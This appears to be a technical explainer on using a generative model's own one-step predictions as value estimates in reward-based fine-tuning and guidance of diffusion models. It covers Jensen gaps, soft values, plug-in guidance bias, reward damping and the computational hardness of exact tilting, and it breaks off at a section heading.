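# Risks of using a model's own predictions as the value estimate in fine-tuning

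## Value estimates and how a model can supply its own

Reward-based fine-tuning adjusts a generative model that already produces plausible images, text or molecules so that its outputs score higher on a chosen reward function. The reward function might be a learned predictor of human preference, or a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. It applies to finished outputs, but the model builds each output in many small steps, and training has to change those steps. Many methods therefore need a value estimate, which is a number that estimates how well an unfinished output will turn out.

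A common way to get a value estimate is to use the model being trained. An image model can predict the finished picture from a noisy intermediate one, and the reward function scores the prediction. A language model can write several continuations of a partial answer, and the share that end correctly becomes the partial answer's score. This saves a great deal of work, but it means that training the model can also change the estimator used to evaluate it.

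### Generation as a sequence of decisions

A diffusion model makes an image by gradually removing noise from x_1, an array of pure Gaussian noise. A neural network produces less and less noisy versions x_t as t falls from 1 to 0, and x_0 is the finished image. Flow-matching models, a closely related family that includes Stable Diffusion 3, do the same with a network that predicts the direction in which to move x_t. A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time.

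Both processes fit the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show how diffusion fits in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. The state is the current noisy sample, the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner one, and the reward is zero at every step except the last. For text, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The model's choice directly determines the next state, so the model doesn't have to learn how an outside world responds to its actions, as a robot would.

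The *policy* is the generative model being fine-tuned, with each denoising step or token treated as a choice. The *reference model* is the frozen pretrained model that the policy starts from. The *terminal reward* is the score r(x_0) of a finished output.

### Why one final score says little about the steps

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method, samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO applies that one advantage to every token of a text, and its image counterpart, Flow-GRPO, applies it to every denoising step, as *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) points out.

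In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) followed two images through denoising for the same prompt and estimated the reward at every step. One estimate dipped at t = 0.86 and the other fell sharply at t = 0.71, but both recovered to about 0.90 by the end. Flow-GRPO would therefore treat the two runs almost identically and give the bad steps the same credit as the good ones.

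The steps also determine different parts of the image. Natural images carry most of their energy in coarse structure, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so layout emerges first and texture last. For example, a step near t = 1 may settle how many dogs are in the picture, while a step near t = 0 sharpens their fur. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes, the passes also differ in importance. Some commit to an operator in a formula or to the control flow of a program, according to *DACA-GRPO* (2026), and others fill in routine tokens.

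Uniform credit can still move the model in the right direction on average. If an early mistake matters, images that begin with it turn out somewhat worse across many samples, and the average update reflects that. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimator behind these methods is unbiased when every sample runs to completion. But uniform credit requires more samples, because each update is very noisy about steps that had little effect on the result. The experiments of Savani and colleagues are consistent with this. Crediting each step with its own estimated gain made training faster, but the finished models differed less: on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, both methods reached 0.60 in one configuration, and the stepwise method led by 0.71 to 0.68 in another.

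The *value* of an unfinished output is the expected terminal reward E[r(x_0) | x_t] if a specified policy completes it. Knowing this value at each step would separate good steps from bad. A step from a state with value 0.5 to one with value 0.7 gets a credit of 0.2, whatever happens afterwards. The policy must be specified because the same half-finished image can have a higher value if the fine-tuned model completes it than if the reference model does.

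### The drift penalty and the soft value

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. Most reward functions are themselves neural networks, and a policy that is free to go anywhere can end up producing artefacts that happen to score well. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The aim becomes to find the distribution q over finished outputs that maximises

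E_q[r(x_0)] − α KL(q ‖ p_ref),

where p_ref is the distribution of the reference model and α sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this expression into

α log Z − α KL(q ‖ p_target), with p_target(x_0) = p_ref(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the second term depends on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best q is therefore p_target. Relative to the reference model, an output whose reward is higher by α becomes about 2.7 times likelier, and an output that the reference model could never produce stays impossible.

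That settles what the finished outputs should look like, but a sampler has to get there one step at a time. The quantity that governs the steps is the *soft value*,

V_soft(x_t) = α log E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t],

where the expectation runs over the ways in which the reference model might complete x_t. For a finished output it is just r(x_0). Write x_s for the next, less noisy sample. Averaging over the next step first and over the remaining steps afterwards gives a recursion,

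exp(V_soft(x_t)/α) = E_ref[exp(V_soft(x_s)/α) | x_t],

and the optimal step follows from it:

p_target(x_s | x_t) = p_ref(x_s | x_t) exp((V_soft(x_s) − V_soft(x_t))/α).

So the optimal policy is the reference model with every possible next step reweighted by the soft value of the state it leads to. Multiplying the step probabilities along a whole path cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves the factor exp(r(x_0)/α) that the target requires. A sampler with exact soft values would need no other information about the reward. Uehara and colleagues also show that when the steps are small and Gaussian, the reweighting amounts to shifting the mean of each step by σ²∇V_soft/α, where σ² is the variance of the step. This is why many methods estimate the gradient of the value as well as the value itself.

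The soft value gives more weight to good outcomes than the ordinary value does. Suppose a half-finished image has an even chance of ending with reward 0 or reward 1 under the reference model. Its ordinary value is 0.5, but its soft value is 0.62 when α is 1 and 0.93 when α is 0.1, because a weak penalty lets the policy steer towards the better ending.

The cancellation leaves one factor at the start of the path, exp(−V_soft(x_1)/α), which depends on the initial noise. Uehara and colleagues remove it by also optimising the distribution of the starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if training leaves that distribution unchanged, the penalised objective misses the target. Its remedy is a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough fresh noise along the way to make the finished image independent of the starting point. If sampling adds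 no noise, the starting point determines the image completely and the penalised objective has nothing left to change. Language models don't have this problem, because every completion of a prompt starts from the same prompt.

### The preview: a guess at the finished sample

The soft value averages over every possible completion, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. The reward function can't be applied directly to the noisy sample either, because it is designed for clean images. Denoisers provide a workaround as a by-product of their training.

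To train a flow-matching model, a developer takes a clean image x_0 and some noise ε, mixes them as x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, and trains the network v to predict the difference ε − x_0 with the smallest possible squared error. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the prediction that minimises squared error is the average over all of them, v(x_t, t) = E[ε − x_0 | x_t]. Subtracting t times this average from x_t removes the noise term and leaves

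x̂_0 = x_t − t v(x_t, t) = E[x_0 | x_t],

the mean of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t. The same formula is also a sampling step. A standard Euler sampler, which follows the current direction in a straight line, moves from t to a lower t′ by x_t′ = x_t + (t′ − t) v(x_t, t), and putting t′ = 0 gives x̂_0. *RadAG* (2026) gives both equations in this form. A one-step *preview*, then, is what comes out when the sampler takes all its remaining steps in one leap.

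For diffusion models in general, with x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t ε, the corresponding result is Tweedie's formula:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + b_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / a_t.

Here p_t is the probability density of noisy samples at level t. A diffusion network learns to estimate the gradient of log p_t, so the conditional mean can be computed at every step, up to the network's error.

Scoring the preview gives r(x̂_0), which many methods use in place of the soft value. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) separate this into two approximations. The first replaces the soft value with the ordinary expected reward, and the second replaces the expected reward with the reward of the expected image. The mean of many sharp images is blurred, so its reward can differ from the average reward of those images. The *preview error* is the difference between the preview's reward and the value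 it stands in for. Tweedie's formula applies to the distribution on which the network was trained, so its guarantee holds for a *reference preview*, made by the frozen reference model, but not for a *current preview*, made by the policy at its current point in training.

Some methods use more computation to get a sharper prediction. Savani and colleagues take five Euler steps from x_t to the finished image. They found that one to three steps gave reward estimates noisy enough to degrade training, and that more than five added little. *DenseGRPO* (2026) runs the sampler deterministically to the end and scores the resulting image. That image is sharp, but it is only one possible ending, so its reward can differ from the average over the random endings that the policy would sample in training. A *rollout* is a full completion sampled from the unfinished output, so it produces one of those random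 endings, and averaging the rewards of several rollouts approximates the value. Ordinary language models that supply their own estimates rely on rollouts because sentences can't be averaged into a sentence, which leaves text with no counterpart to the blurred mean.

### Three sources of an estimate

The simplest way to estimate value is to finish the output, score it, and use that score as the value of every state along the way. Another is to train a critic, a separate network that learns to predict the terminal reward from an unfinished output. The last is to use the model itself, through previews or extra rollouts.

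| Source | Cost | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome | One reward evaluation per finished output | High: one random ending stands for all | None, for the value of the policy that finished it |
| Learned critic | Data and training beforehand, then one pass per state | Low | Whatever the critic has failed to learn |
| Model's preview | Little beyond sampling, plus a reward evaluation | None for a given x_t | The preview error, usually largest at high noise |
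| Model's rollouts | Several full completions per state | Falls with the number of rollouts | None, for the value of the policy that samples them |

Estimating values with rollouts takes many denoising steps. Four rollouts from every intermediate state of a 20-step sampler need 760 steps beyond the original 20. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average of four rollouts still has a standard error of 0.25. Some methods need fewer steps because they branch a trajectory at only a few chosen points, so that many endings share a beginning. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) surveys several of them. Rollouts are also unbiased only for the ordinary value. An estimate of the soft value takes the logarithm of an average, which is too low on average when there are few samples.

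The preview, by contrast, has no sampling noise but is biased, and Uehara and colleagues stress that more samples do not reduce this bias. It can still be more accurate than an unbiased but very noisy estimate. Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem simple enough to have an exact answer. With limited samples, estimators that simulated only some of the remaining steps and then scored a preview could be more accurate than full rollouts, and they took less computation. At high noise levels, however, previews made after simulating one step were badly biased.

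A critic would in principle avoid both the preview's bias and the rollout's noise. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the method that GRPO simplifies, uses one. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains that image researchers largely set critics aside because they are hard to build. Matching the breadth of modern reward models on noisy inputs would take data and computation on the same scale, and the work would have to be repeated for every new image model or reward function. Smaller critics were less accurate and generalised less well.

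Those reasons have weakened. The same paper builds a "stitched" critic by joining the early layers of a frozen diffusion model to the later layers of an existing reward model, then training the combination for about 10 GPU-hours with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512 pixels. The reward model HPSv3 picked the human-preferred image 85.5% of the time when given clean images, and its stitched counterpart did so 84.5% of the time at noise level 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.9. Using stitched critics to stop sampling early cut one fine-tuning run from 191.5 to 84.7 GPU-hours with almost the same final scores. These critics learned from artificially noised images rather than samples from the policy, so they estimate value under the original data distribution, and the policy gradually moves away from that distribution during fine-tuning.

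### Why practitioners use the model itself

Researchers use the model's own prediction as the value estimate largely because it is convenient. The sampler already runs the denoiser at every step, so Savani and colleagues call the one-step preview "essentially free". Researchers don't have to design and store a second network or keep it in step with the policy, and they can use a new reward function immediately. If the reward function is differentiable, the preview also gives a gradient of the estimated value with respect to x_t. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) justifies the approximation by noting that value networks are hard to train for diffusion models. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) describes the same approximation for work on proteins.

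Another reason to use a preview is that it is informative from the first update, while a new critic must be trained before its estimates are useful. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) starts with the gradient of the preview's reward and adds a small *correction network* to learn the preview's error, because learning the whole value from the final reward is slow over long sequences. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to flow matching, again to avoid the time it takes to learn the value gradient from scratch.

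A value estimate that comes from the policy can change as the policy changes, so measuring its error once may not be enough to decide whether the savings justify using it. A distorted estimate shifts the policy, which then produces the next estimate, and the distortion may shrink or grow. One question is therefore when errors reinforce themselves. This danger has a long history in methods that use *bootstrapping*, which means training one value estimate towards another instead of towards an observed outcome.

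Training can also exploit errors in the value estimate. Savani and colleagues reward the change in the estimate from one step to the next, and those changes add up to the final reward minus the estimate at the start. They argue that maximising the reward of their previews directly would produce high-scoring previews instead of a high-scoring final image. This failure, raising the value estimate without raising the terminal reward it is meant to predict, is *estimate exploitation*. It differs from *reward hacking*, in which the terminal reward rises but the output still fails the aim behind it. A perfect reward function would rule out reward hacking but not estimate exploitation.

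## Why the reward of a prediction differs from the expected reward

Preview error, r(x̂_0) minus the value, sometimes arises because the denoiser predicts the wrong mean or the reward function misjudges images. Perfect networks would not remove the error, because the reward of an average usually differs from the average of the rewards. To see this, suppose the frozen reference model predicts the mean exactly and the reward function measures exactly what the developer wants.

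### A model with two possible outputs

Suppose a model's finished sample is either +1 or −1, with equal chance. At t = 1 the noisy sample contains no information about which it will be, so the preview is their mean, 0, which the model never produces as a finished sample.

| Reward function | Reward of the preview | Ordinary value | Soft value (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = x² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r = −x² | 0 | −1 | −1 |
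| r = 2x | 0 | 0 | 1.325 |

With r = x², both endings earn 1, so the value is 1, but the preview earns 0 and understates it. With r = −x², both endings earn −1, and the preview overstates the value by the same amount. With r = 2x, the endings earn 2 and −2, and the preview's reward of 0 is the correct average. The soft value is higher, log((e² + e⁻²)/2) = 1.325, because a policy that can steer would mostly end at +1.

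The error shrinks as the noise falls. For this model the exact preview is tanh((1 − t)x_t/t²). If the random noise happens to be zero, +1 becomes the noisy sample x_t = 1 − t. The preview of that sample is 0.06 at t = 0.8, 0.76 at t = 0.5, and almost exactly 1 at t = 0.2. With r = x², the preview errors at the same values of t are −0.996, −0.42, and almost 0.

### The Jensen gap

The signs in the table follow from Jensen's inequality. If a function is convex (it curves upwards), its value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. The inequality reverses for concave functions. Previews therefore understate convex rewards and overstate concave ones. Diffusion researchers call this difference the *Jensen gap*. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, credits the analysis of this gap to *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022), which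 reconstructs images from noisy measurements by scoring the one-step denoised estimate.

The size of the gap depends on how sharply the reward curves and how uncertain the finished sample still is. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) proves a bound that combines the two. If the gradient of r changes by at most L per unit of distance, the preview overstates the value by at most

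(L/2) × tr Cov[x_0 | x_t],

where the trace adds up the remaining variance of x_0 in every direction. The same argument applied to −r limits how far the preview can understate the value. The reward −‖x − a‖², which penalises squared distance from a target point a, meets the bound exactly: L is 2 and the gap equals the remaining variance. For a neural reward function nobody knows L, and it may be very large, so the bound explains why the gap closes at low noise but gives no usable number at high noise.

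A linear reward has no such Jensen gap, but in the example with r = 2x the preview's reward still fell below the soft value. This second gap also follows from Jensen's inequality, because the soft value averages exp(r/α), which is convex in r. When rewards vary little compared with α, the soft value exceeds the ordinary value by about Var[r(x_0) | x_t]/(2α). Raising α from 1 to 10 in the example cuts the difference from 1.325 to 0.20. The ordinary value is therefore a reasonable substitute for the soft value when the drift penalty is strong, but a poor one when it is weak. For convex rewards the two gaps add up, because both leave the preview's reward below the soft value. For concave rewards they have opposite signs and may partly cancel.

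### Errors in the gradient

Many methods use only the gradient of the estimate, so a small error can do a lot of harm if it varies quickly with x_t, while an error that is the same at every x_t does none. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) warns that accurate values do not guarantee accurate gradients.

Kim derives the gradient error exactly for the ordinary value V. With an exact denoiser,

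∇V(x_t) = ((1 − t)/t²) Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t].

The gradient points from the average of the possible clean samples towards those that score above average. Differentiating the preview's reward gives the same formula with r replaced by r̄, the straight-line approximation to r at the preview. The error is therefore

∇r(x̂_0) − ∇V(x_t) = −((1 − t)/t²) Cov[x_0, r(x_0) − r̄(x_0) | x_t],

where the first gradient is also taken with respect to x_t. It vanishes for linear rewards. For smooth rewards it fades at low noise, where all the possible clean samples lie close together and a straight line fits well. It can be large when they fall into several separate clusters, or modes.

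In the two-outcome model, the preview's reward gives a misleading gradient. With r = −x², both endings earn −1, so the true gradient is zero everywhere and steering cannot raise the reward. The preview's reward is −tanh²((1 − t)x_t/t²), which peaks at x_t = 0. Its gradient therefore pushes every noisy sample towards 0, where both endings are equally likely, even though the sample must still end at +1 or −1.

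Kim checked the prediction on a two-dimensional mixture with a known value. As the noise grew, the preview's gradient became less aligned with the true gradient, and samples guided by it bunched towards the centre of the rewarded mode. On the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the true value is unknown, so Kim measured how much one guided step raised HPSv2, a learned score of human preference. Preview-based steps gained less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. This test is indirect, since a high-noise step might gain less even with a perfect gradient. Steps guided by the stitched critic also weakened at high noise, but because the critic had learned from dataset images, whose average reward differs from that of the generator's own samples.

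Kim's remedy is to take one deterministic step from x_t to a less noisy state, evaluate the critic there, and backpropagate the gradient to x_t through the generator. The preference scores HPSv2 and PickScore were highest when the step ended between 0.8t and 0.6t. A step to 0 would produce the preview again, with its Jensen gap, and without any step the critic would be evaluated at t, where it is least reliable.

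### Blurred previews and the reward model's training data

Reward models learn from finished images, so a blurred preview can be unlike anything in their training data, and its score may be arbitrary. In the two-outcome model with r = x², changing r(0) from 0 to 100 would change the preview error from −1 to 99 without altering any terminal reward, because the model never produces 0. The smoothness constant L in the bound above has the same weakness, since it depends on the reward's behaviour between real images as well as on the images themselves.

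Jain and colleagues found that even for a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, value estimates from one-step predictions were "essentially random" at higher noise levels. They attribute this to the learned denoiser, which only approximates the true one. But they plot the squared distance between predictions and actual data samples, and even an exact denoiser would have an error equal to the remaining variance of x_0, so a better network would have removed only part of the error.

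One solution is to score noisy inputs directly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model that takes x_t and the noise level as inputs, so it doesn't need a prediction of the final image. Another is to take several sampling steps (Savani and colleagues use five) and score the sharper result. This image looks more like the training data, but it shows only one possible outcome. In the two-outcome model, a full deterministic run ends at +1 if x_t is above 0 and at −1 if it is below. Scoring that endpoint gives the correct expected reward for r = x² and r = −x². For r = 2x, it gives 2 or −2 at the start of sampling, where the expected reward is 0.

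### An exact calculation for Gaussian outputs

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) derives in closed form how these approximations affect finished samples. It studies guidance at sampling time, where the generator stays frozen and each denoising step receives an extra push along an estimated gradient of the soft value. The reference model produces a Gaussian with mean μ, whose variance along one direction is σ. The reward is −‖x − a‖², and λ = 1/α sets its strength. Sampling follows the memoryless noise schedule, so exact guidance would produce the target distribution p_ref(x_0) exp(λr(x_0)).

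The usual way to estimate the soft value, called the plug-in estimate, is to draw k completions, or *particles*, average exp(λr) over them and take the logarithm. Developers often keep k small to save computation. With k = 1, the logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves λr(X) for a single completion X. Over many small steps the randomness averages out, and the push becomes λ times the gradient of the ordinary value, so it doesn't reflect how the soft value differs from the ordinary one.

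For a Gaussian this push is also exactly λ times the gradient of the reward at the preview. A completion has the form X = x̂_0(x_t) + ξ, where the distribution of the random part ξ does not depend on x_t. The preview is a linear function of x_t plus a constant, so it has a fixed matrix of derivatives J. Then

∇[λr(X)] = −2λJᵀ(x̂_0 + ξ − a),

and since ξ averages to zero, the mean push is

−2λJᵀ(x̂_0 − a) = λ∇r(x̂_0(x_t)).

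In the Gaussian case, the preview overestimates the ordinary value by the remaining variance of x_0, but that variance is the same for every x_t at a given noise level, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The error in the gradient comes entirely from using the ordinary value instead of the soft value.

The correct push along each direction is the same expression divided by 1 + 2λσ_t, where

σ_t = σt² / (t² + (1 − t)²σ)

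is the variance of x_0 that remains once x_t is known. At t = 1 all the variance remains, so with λσ = 1 the one-particle push is three times too strong. It becomes correct only as t approaches 0.

Dandapanthula and Boffi solve for the finished distribution. Call the fraction of the distance from μ to a that the mean travels the *pull*. Exact guidance gives

pull = 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ), variance = σ/(1 + 2λσ),

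and one-particle guidance gives

pull = √(πλσ) e^(−λσ) erfi(√(λσ)), variance = σe^(−2λσ),

where erfi is a standard special function, the imaginary error function. These formulas give the following values.

| λσ | Correct pull | One-particle pull | Correct variance | One-particle variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.833σ | 0.819σ |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.333σ | 0.135σ |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.143σ | 0.002σ |

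With a weak reward, the approximation is nearly harmless. At λσ = 1, the mean should move two-thirds of the way to the reward's maximum, but it overshoots, and the samples have less than half the variance they should. At λσ = 3, the mean ends further from a than it would under exact guidance, and the samples have almost no diversity.

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, meaning that the samples gain reward at the expense of fidelity to the reference model. The sampler drifts further than the penalty was supposed to allow. The term fits loosely, because the reward function has no flaw to exploit. At λσ = 1, this is not estimate exploitation either, because the terminal reward really is higher than under the correct target. Lowering λ does not fix the problem, because reducing λσ from 1 to about 0.55 restores the variance to the intended 0.333σ but makes the pull 0.77 instead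 of 0.67.

Other common choices change the error without removing it. The memoryless schedule is numerically unstable near pure noise, so practitioners usually use less noise there, which biases even exact guidance in the opposite direction, with too little pull and too much variance. The two biases partly offset each other, but no practical schedule reaches the target. Flow map reward guidance scores the endpoint of a deterministic run instead of a random completion. Its mean never overshoots, but its variance is σe^(−2πλ√σ), which also shrinks exponentially, so sharper predictions alone don't remove the error.

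The result depends on the reward being curved. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) tests a Gaussian model with the linear reward r = x and shows that the plug-in estimate has no bias for any number of particles. In this case, the soft value exceeds the preview's reward by the same amount at every x_t, so their gradients agree. A method that passes such a test may still fail when the reward is curved or the model's distribution has several modes.

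### Why more samples help slowly

As k grows without limit, the plug-in estimate converges to exact guidance, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the convergence is slow. For their Gaussian problem, the finished samples with k particles can be paired with those with one particle so that no pair is further apart than a constant times √(log k). Doubling this bound requires raising k to the fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096.

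The particles can correct the push only by giving more weight to the completions that happen to land nearer to a. This correction is limited because the best of k Gaussian draws lies, on average, at most about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. The error in the one-particle push grows in proportion to the distance between the preview and a, so the limit matters most for samples that start far from the reward's maximum. The limit is an upper bound on the improvement and does not determine how much eight particles help a typical sample. In the experiments with Gaussian mixtures, eight particles still left the samples visibly too concentrated.

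### Choosing between modes

Gaussian outputs form a single cluster, but an image model's outputs may form several modes with quite different compositions. Exact guidance weights each mode by how well it explains x_t and by the reward available there, so it can steer x_t strongly toward a distant mode with a high reward. A completion sampled from x_t usually lands in the mode that x_t is already moving toward. The reward gradient at that completion shows how to increase the reward within that mode, but not whether other modes have higher rewards.

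In the two-outcome model with r = 2x and α = 1, let m be the preview. The preview's reward is 2m, which always rises at a rate of 2 per unit of m. The soft value is log(cosh 2 + m sinh 2), which rises at a rate of 0.96 when m = 0, about 0.49 when m is near 1 and almost 27 when m is near −1. The preview's reward therefore pushes the sample too strongly when it is undecided or already heading for the better outcome, and much too weakly when it is heading for the worse one.

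Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a more extreme version. Their model has two equally likely, symmetric modes, and the reward is 0 for positive samples and −R for negative ones. Under the correct target, a sample is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)). Under plug-in guidance, the probability is 1/2 for any finite number of particles, because the reward is flat on either side of zero and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The example is designed so that gradients fail, and the same guidance did shift samples towards the right mode when the reward was a smooth bump.

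*Best-of-n* sampling, which runs the sampler n times and keeps the highest-scoring result, compensates for this. In the two-mode problem, it finds a positive sample with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In simulation, single guided samples were positive 50.2% of the time, and best-of-n raised this to 74.0%, 93.1% and 99.6% for n = 2, 4 and 8. Best-of-n selects using only the terminal reward, so preview errors cannot affect the selection. But it samples from a different distribution than the intended one. If λR = 1, a positive sample should appear 73% of the time. Best-of-2 is close to this at 75%, but best-of-4 overshoots at 94%.

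### Reward damping

The Gaussian formulas also suggest a remedy for the excessive concentration within a mode. Since the one-particle push is too strong by the factor 1 + 2λσ_t, dividing by that factor makes it correct:

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λσ_t).

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this *reward damping*. It weakens the reward at high noise, where most of the variance remains, and restores its full strength by the end. It requires no extra computation, and it recovers the target exactly for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Real models have no single known σ, so the developer has to tune it, and the formula does not address the choice between modes.

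The experiments compared ordinary and damped guidance on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how blue an image was. For a prompt about a fox in a sweater, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of the fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and left the fox orange. Another reward measured the brightness of a circular region relative to the rest of the image. Ordinary guidance brightened the scene by removing the welder, while damped guidance kept the welder. With ImageReward, a learned preference model, ordinary guidance produced an archaeologist without the brush that the prompt asked for. Damped guidance matched or beat eight-particle guidance with an eighth of the computation per step.

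These comparisons support damping as a heuristic more than they test the theory. Dandapanthula and Boffi generated four images per condition, rescaled the gradient to unit length, applied guidance at only five steps, and chose the strength and the damping separately for each prompt.

A further test measured the terminal reward by asking a vision-language model whether images of a diner clearly showed a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE". The model's average probability of "yes" was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with one-particle guidance and 0.83 with damping. One-particle guidance therefore lowered the average reward, although the uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap, with 20 images per condition. Keeping the best of 16 brought all the methods, including no guidance, to between 0.90 and 0.91, so for this reward the choice of starting noise mattered more than the quality of the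 gradient.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

Guidance adjusts sampling without changing the model, while fine-tuning builds the adjustment into the model's weights. If training teaches the policy to reproduce steps guided by the reference preview, a perfectly trained policy samples from the same distribution as the guided sampler. The Gaussian formulas then describe the best result such training can achieve, and more training or a larger network would only bring the policy closer to the wrong distribution. The correction networks of Liu, Xiao and colleagues address this error by learning the difference between the preview's gradient and the gradient that the target distribution requires.

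Methods that score previews without differentiating them avoid the zero-gradient failure, because a reward that is flat within each mode still gives different scores to samples in different modes. If such a method compares samples from the same prompt at the same noise level, any preview error they all share also cancels. The error that varies between samples remains, and it can favour a sample merely because its preview is less blurred.

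Jensen gaps also make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. Savani and colleagues measured how much the estimated PickScore changed at each step for 256 prompts. It changed most in the early steps, so they concluded that decisions about composition drive most of the improvement. They may be right, but the estimate also changes as uncertainty about the outcome resolves. In the two-outcome model with r = x², it rises from 0 to 1 in every run, even though no step improves the outcome. The five-step previews that Savani and colleagues use should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it.

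This assumes that a fixed model makes the predictions. If the policy makes its own predictions during training, each update can change the prediction error, which may in turn affect later updates.

### Exact tilting can be computationally hard

Damping works because the correction is simple for a Gaussian. Whether a correction that takes little compute exists for every model and reward is a question for complexity theory. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies sampling from p_ref(x) exp(r(x)) with access to an exact denoiser at every noise level.

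Linear rewards are easy. For r(x) = v·x, they show that the original denoiser gives the exact answer if its input is shifted. With the noise convention x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, the correct preview under the target is the ordinary preview made from

x_t + t²v/(1 − t).

In the two-outcome model with v = 2, shifting x_t = 0 in this way gives a preview of tanh 2 = 0.96, which is the correct mean for a model that now picks +1 about 98% of the time. So when the plain preview misses the soft value, one more call to the denoiser can supply the missing information.

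Quadratic rewards can be much harder. The proof uses d independent copies of the two-outcome model, so a finished sample x is a list of d signs. Given whole numbers w_1, …, w_d, the reward is −(d + 5)(w·x)², which is highest when the numbers marked + and those marked − have equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. If such splits exist, the target distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on them, so an efficient sampler would find one. Moitra and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can handle all such rewards unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

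The preview fails completely on this problem, although the denoiser is exact and easy to compute, with one tanh per coordinate. At t = 1 the preview is a list of zeros, and w·0 = 0, so it gets the highest possible reward for any set of numbers, even when no equal split exists.

The result covers training as well as guidance, because a fine-tuning procedure that reached the target efficiently for every model and reward would also solve the partition problem. But the result applies only to the worst case. The construction needs very large reward coefficients, and the proof does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with their size. The result also does not cover typical image models, and the same kind of reward was easy to handle for Gaussian outputs.

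Tractability also depends on whether the reward curves upwards or downwards. Quadratic rewards that curve upwards are tractable if they depend on only a few directions, because exp(r) is then an average of exponentials of linear functions, each of which the shifted denoiser can handle. They are hard again if the number of directions is unlimited. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the positive result to convex rewards in general, with a running time that grows exponentially in the number of directions.

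They also show that some of the difficulty comes from the KL penalty, which requires the sampler to change the probabilities of outputs that the reference model already produces. This can mean finding very rare ones. A Wasserstein penalty depends instead on how far each sample moves, so the developer can draw an ordinary sample x and look for the point y that maximises r(y) minus the penalty for moving from x to y. For concave rewards and a squared-distance penalty, this optimisation is easy, even where the KL version is intractable. However, the Wasserstein penalty leads to a different target distribution, which may include outputs that the reference model would never have produced.

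Both papers assume an exact denoiser. A trained denoiser is accurate on average over noisy samples from the reference model, but a steered sampler reaches other states, where the denoiser's errors may be much larger.

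## Which model makes the prediction, and where gradients flow

The preview x̂_0 can come from the frozen reference model, the current policy, or a third model, and the notation does not show which. The notation also does not show whether training can raise the preview's reward by changing the predictor itself or only by changing the noisy sample that the predictor receives. These choices are separate, and together they determine how the value estimate can change during training.

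Write D_θ for the one-step prediction of a policy with weights θ, so that its preview is x̂_0 = D_θ(x_t). A change in θ can affect the preview's reward in two ways:

dr(x̂_0)/dθ = ∇r(x̂_0) · [∂D_θ/∂θ + (∂D_θ/∂x_t)(dx_t/dθ)].

The term ∂D_θ/∂θ is the *predictor path*, which measures how the predicted image changes when the network changes but the noisy sample is held fixed. The remaining product is the *state path*, which measures how the prediction changes because earlier denoising steps produce a different noisy sample, with the prediction rule held fixed.

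A stop-gradient can block either path, and freezing the predictor also blocks the predictor path. However, a stop-gradient holds the prediction constant only during a single update. If the policy is the predictor, its next preview comes from the updated weights. Only a frozen network gives the same preview for the same noisy sample throughout training.

### Training through the predictor: ReFL and DRaFT-K

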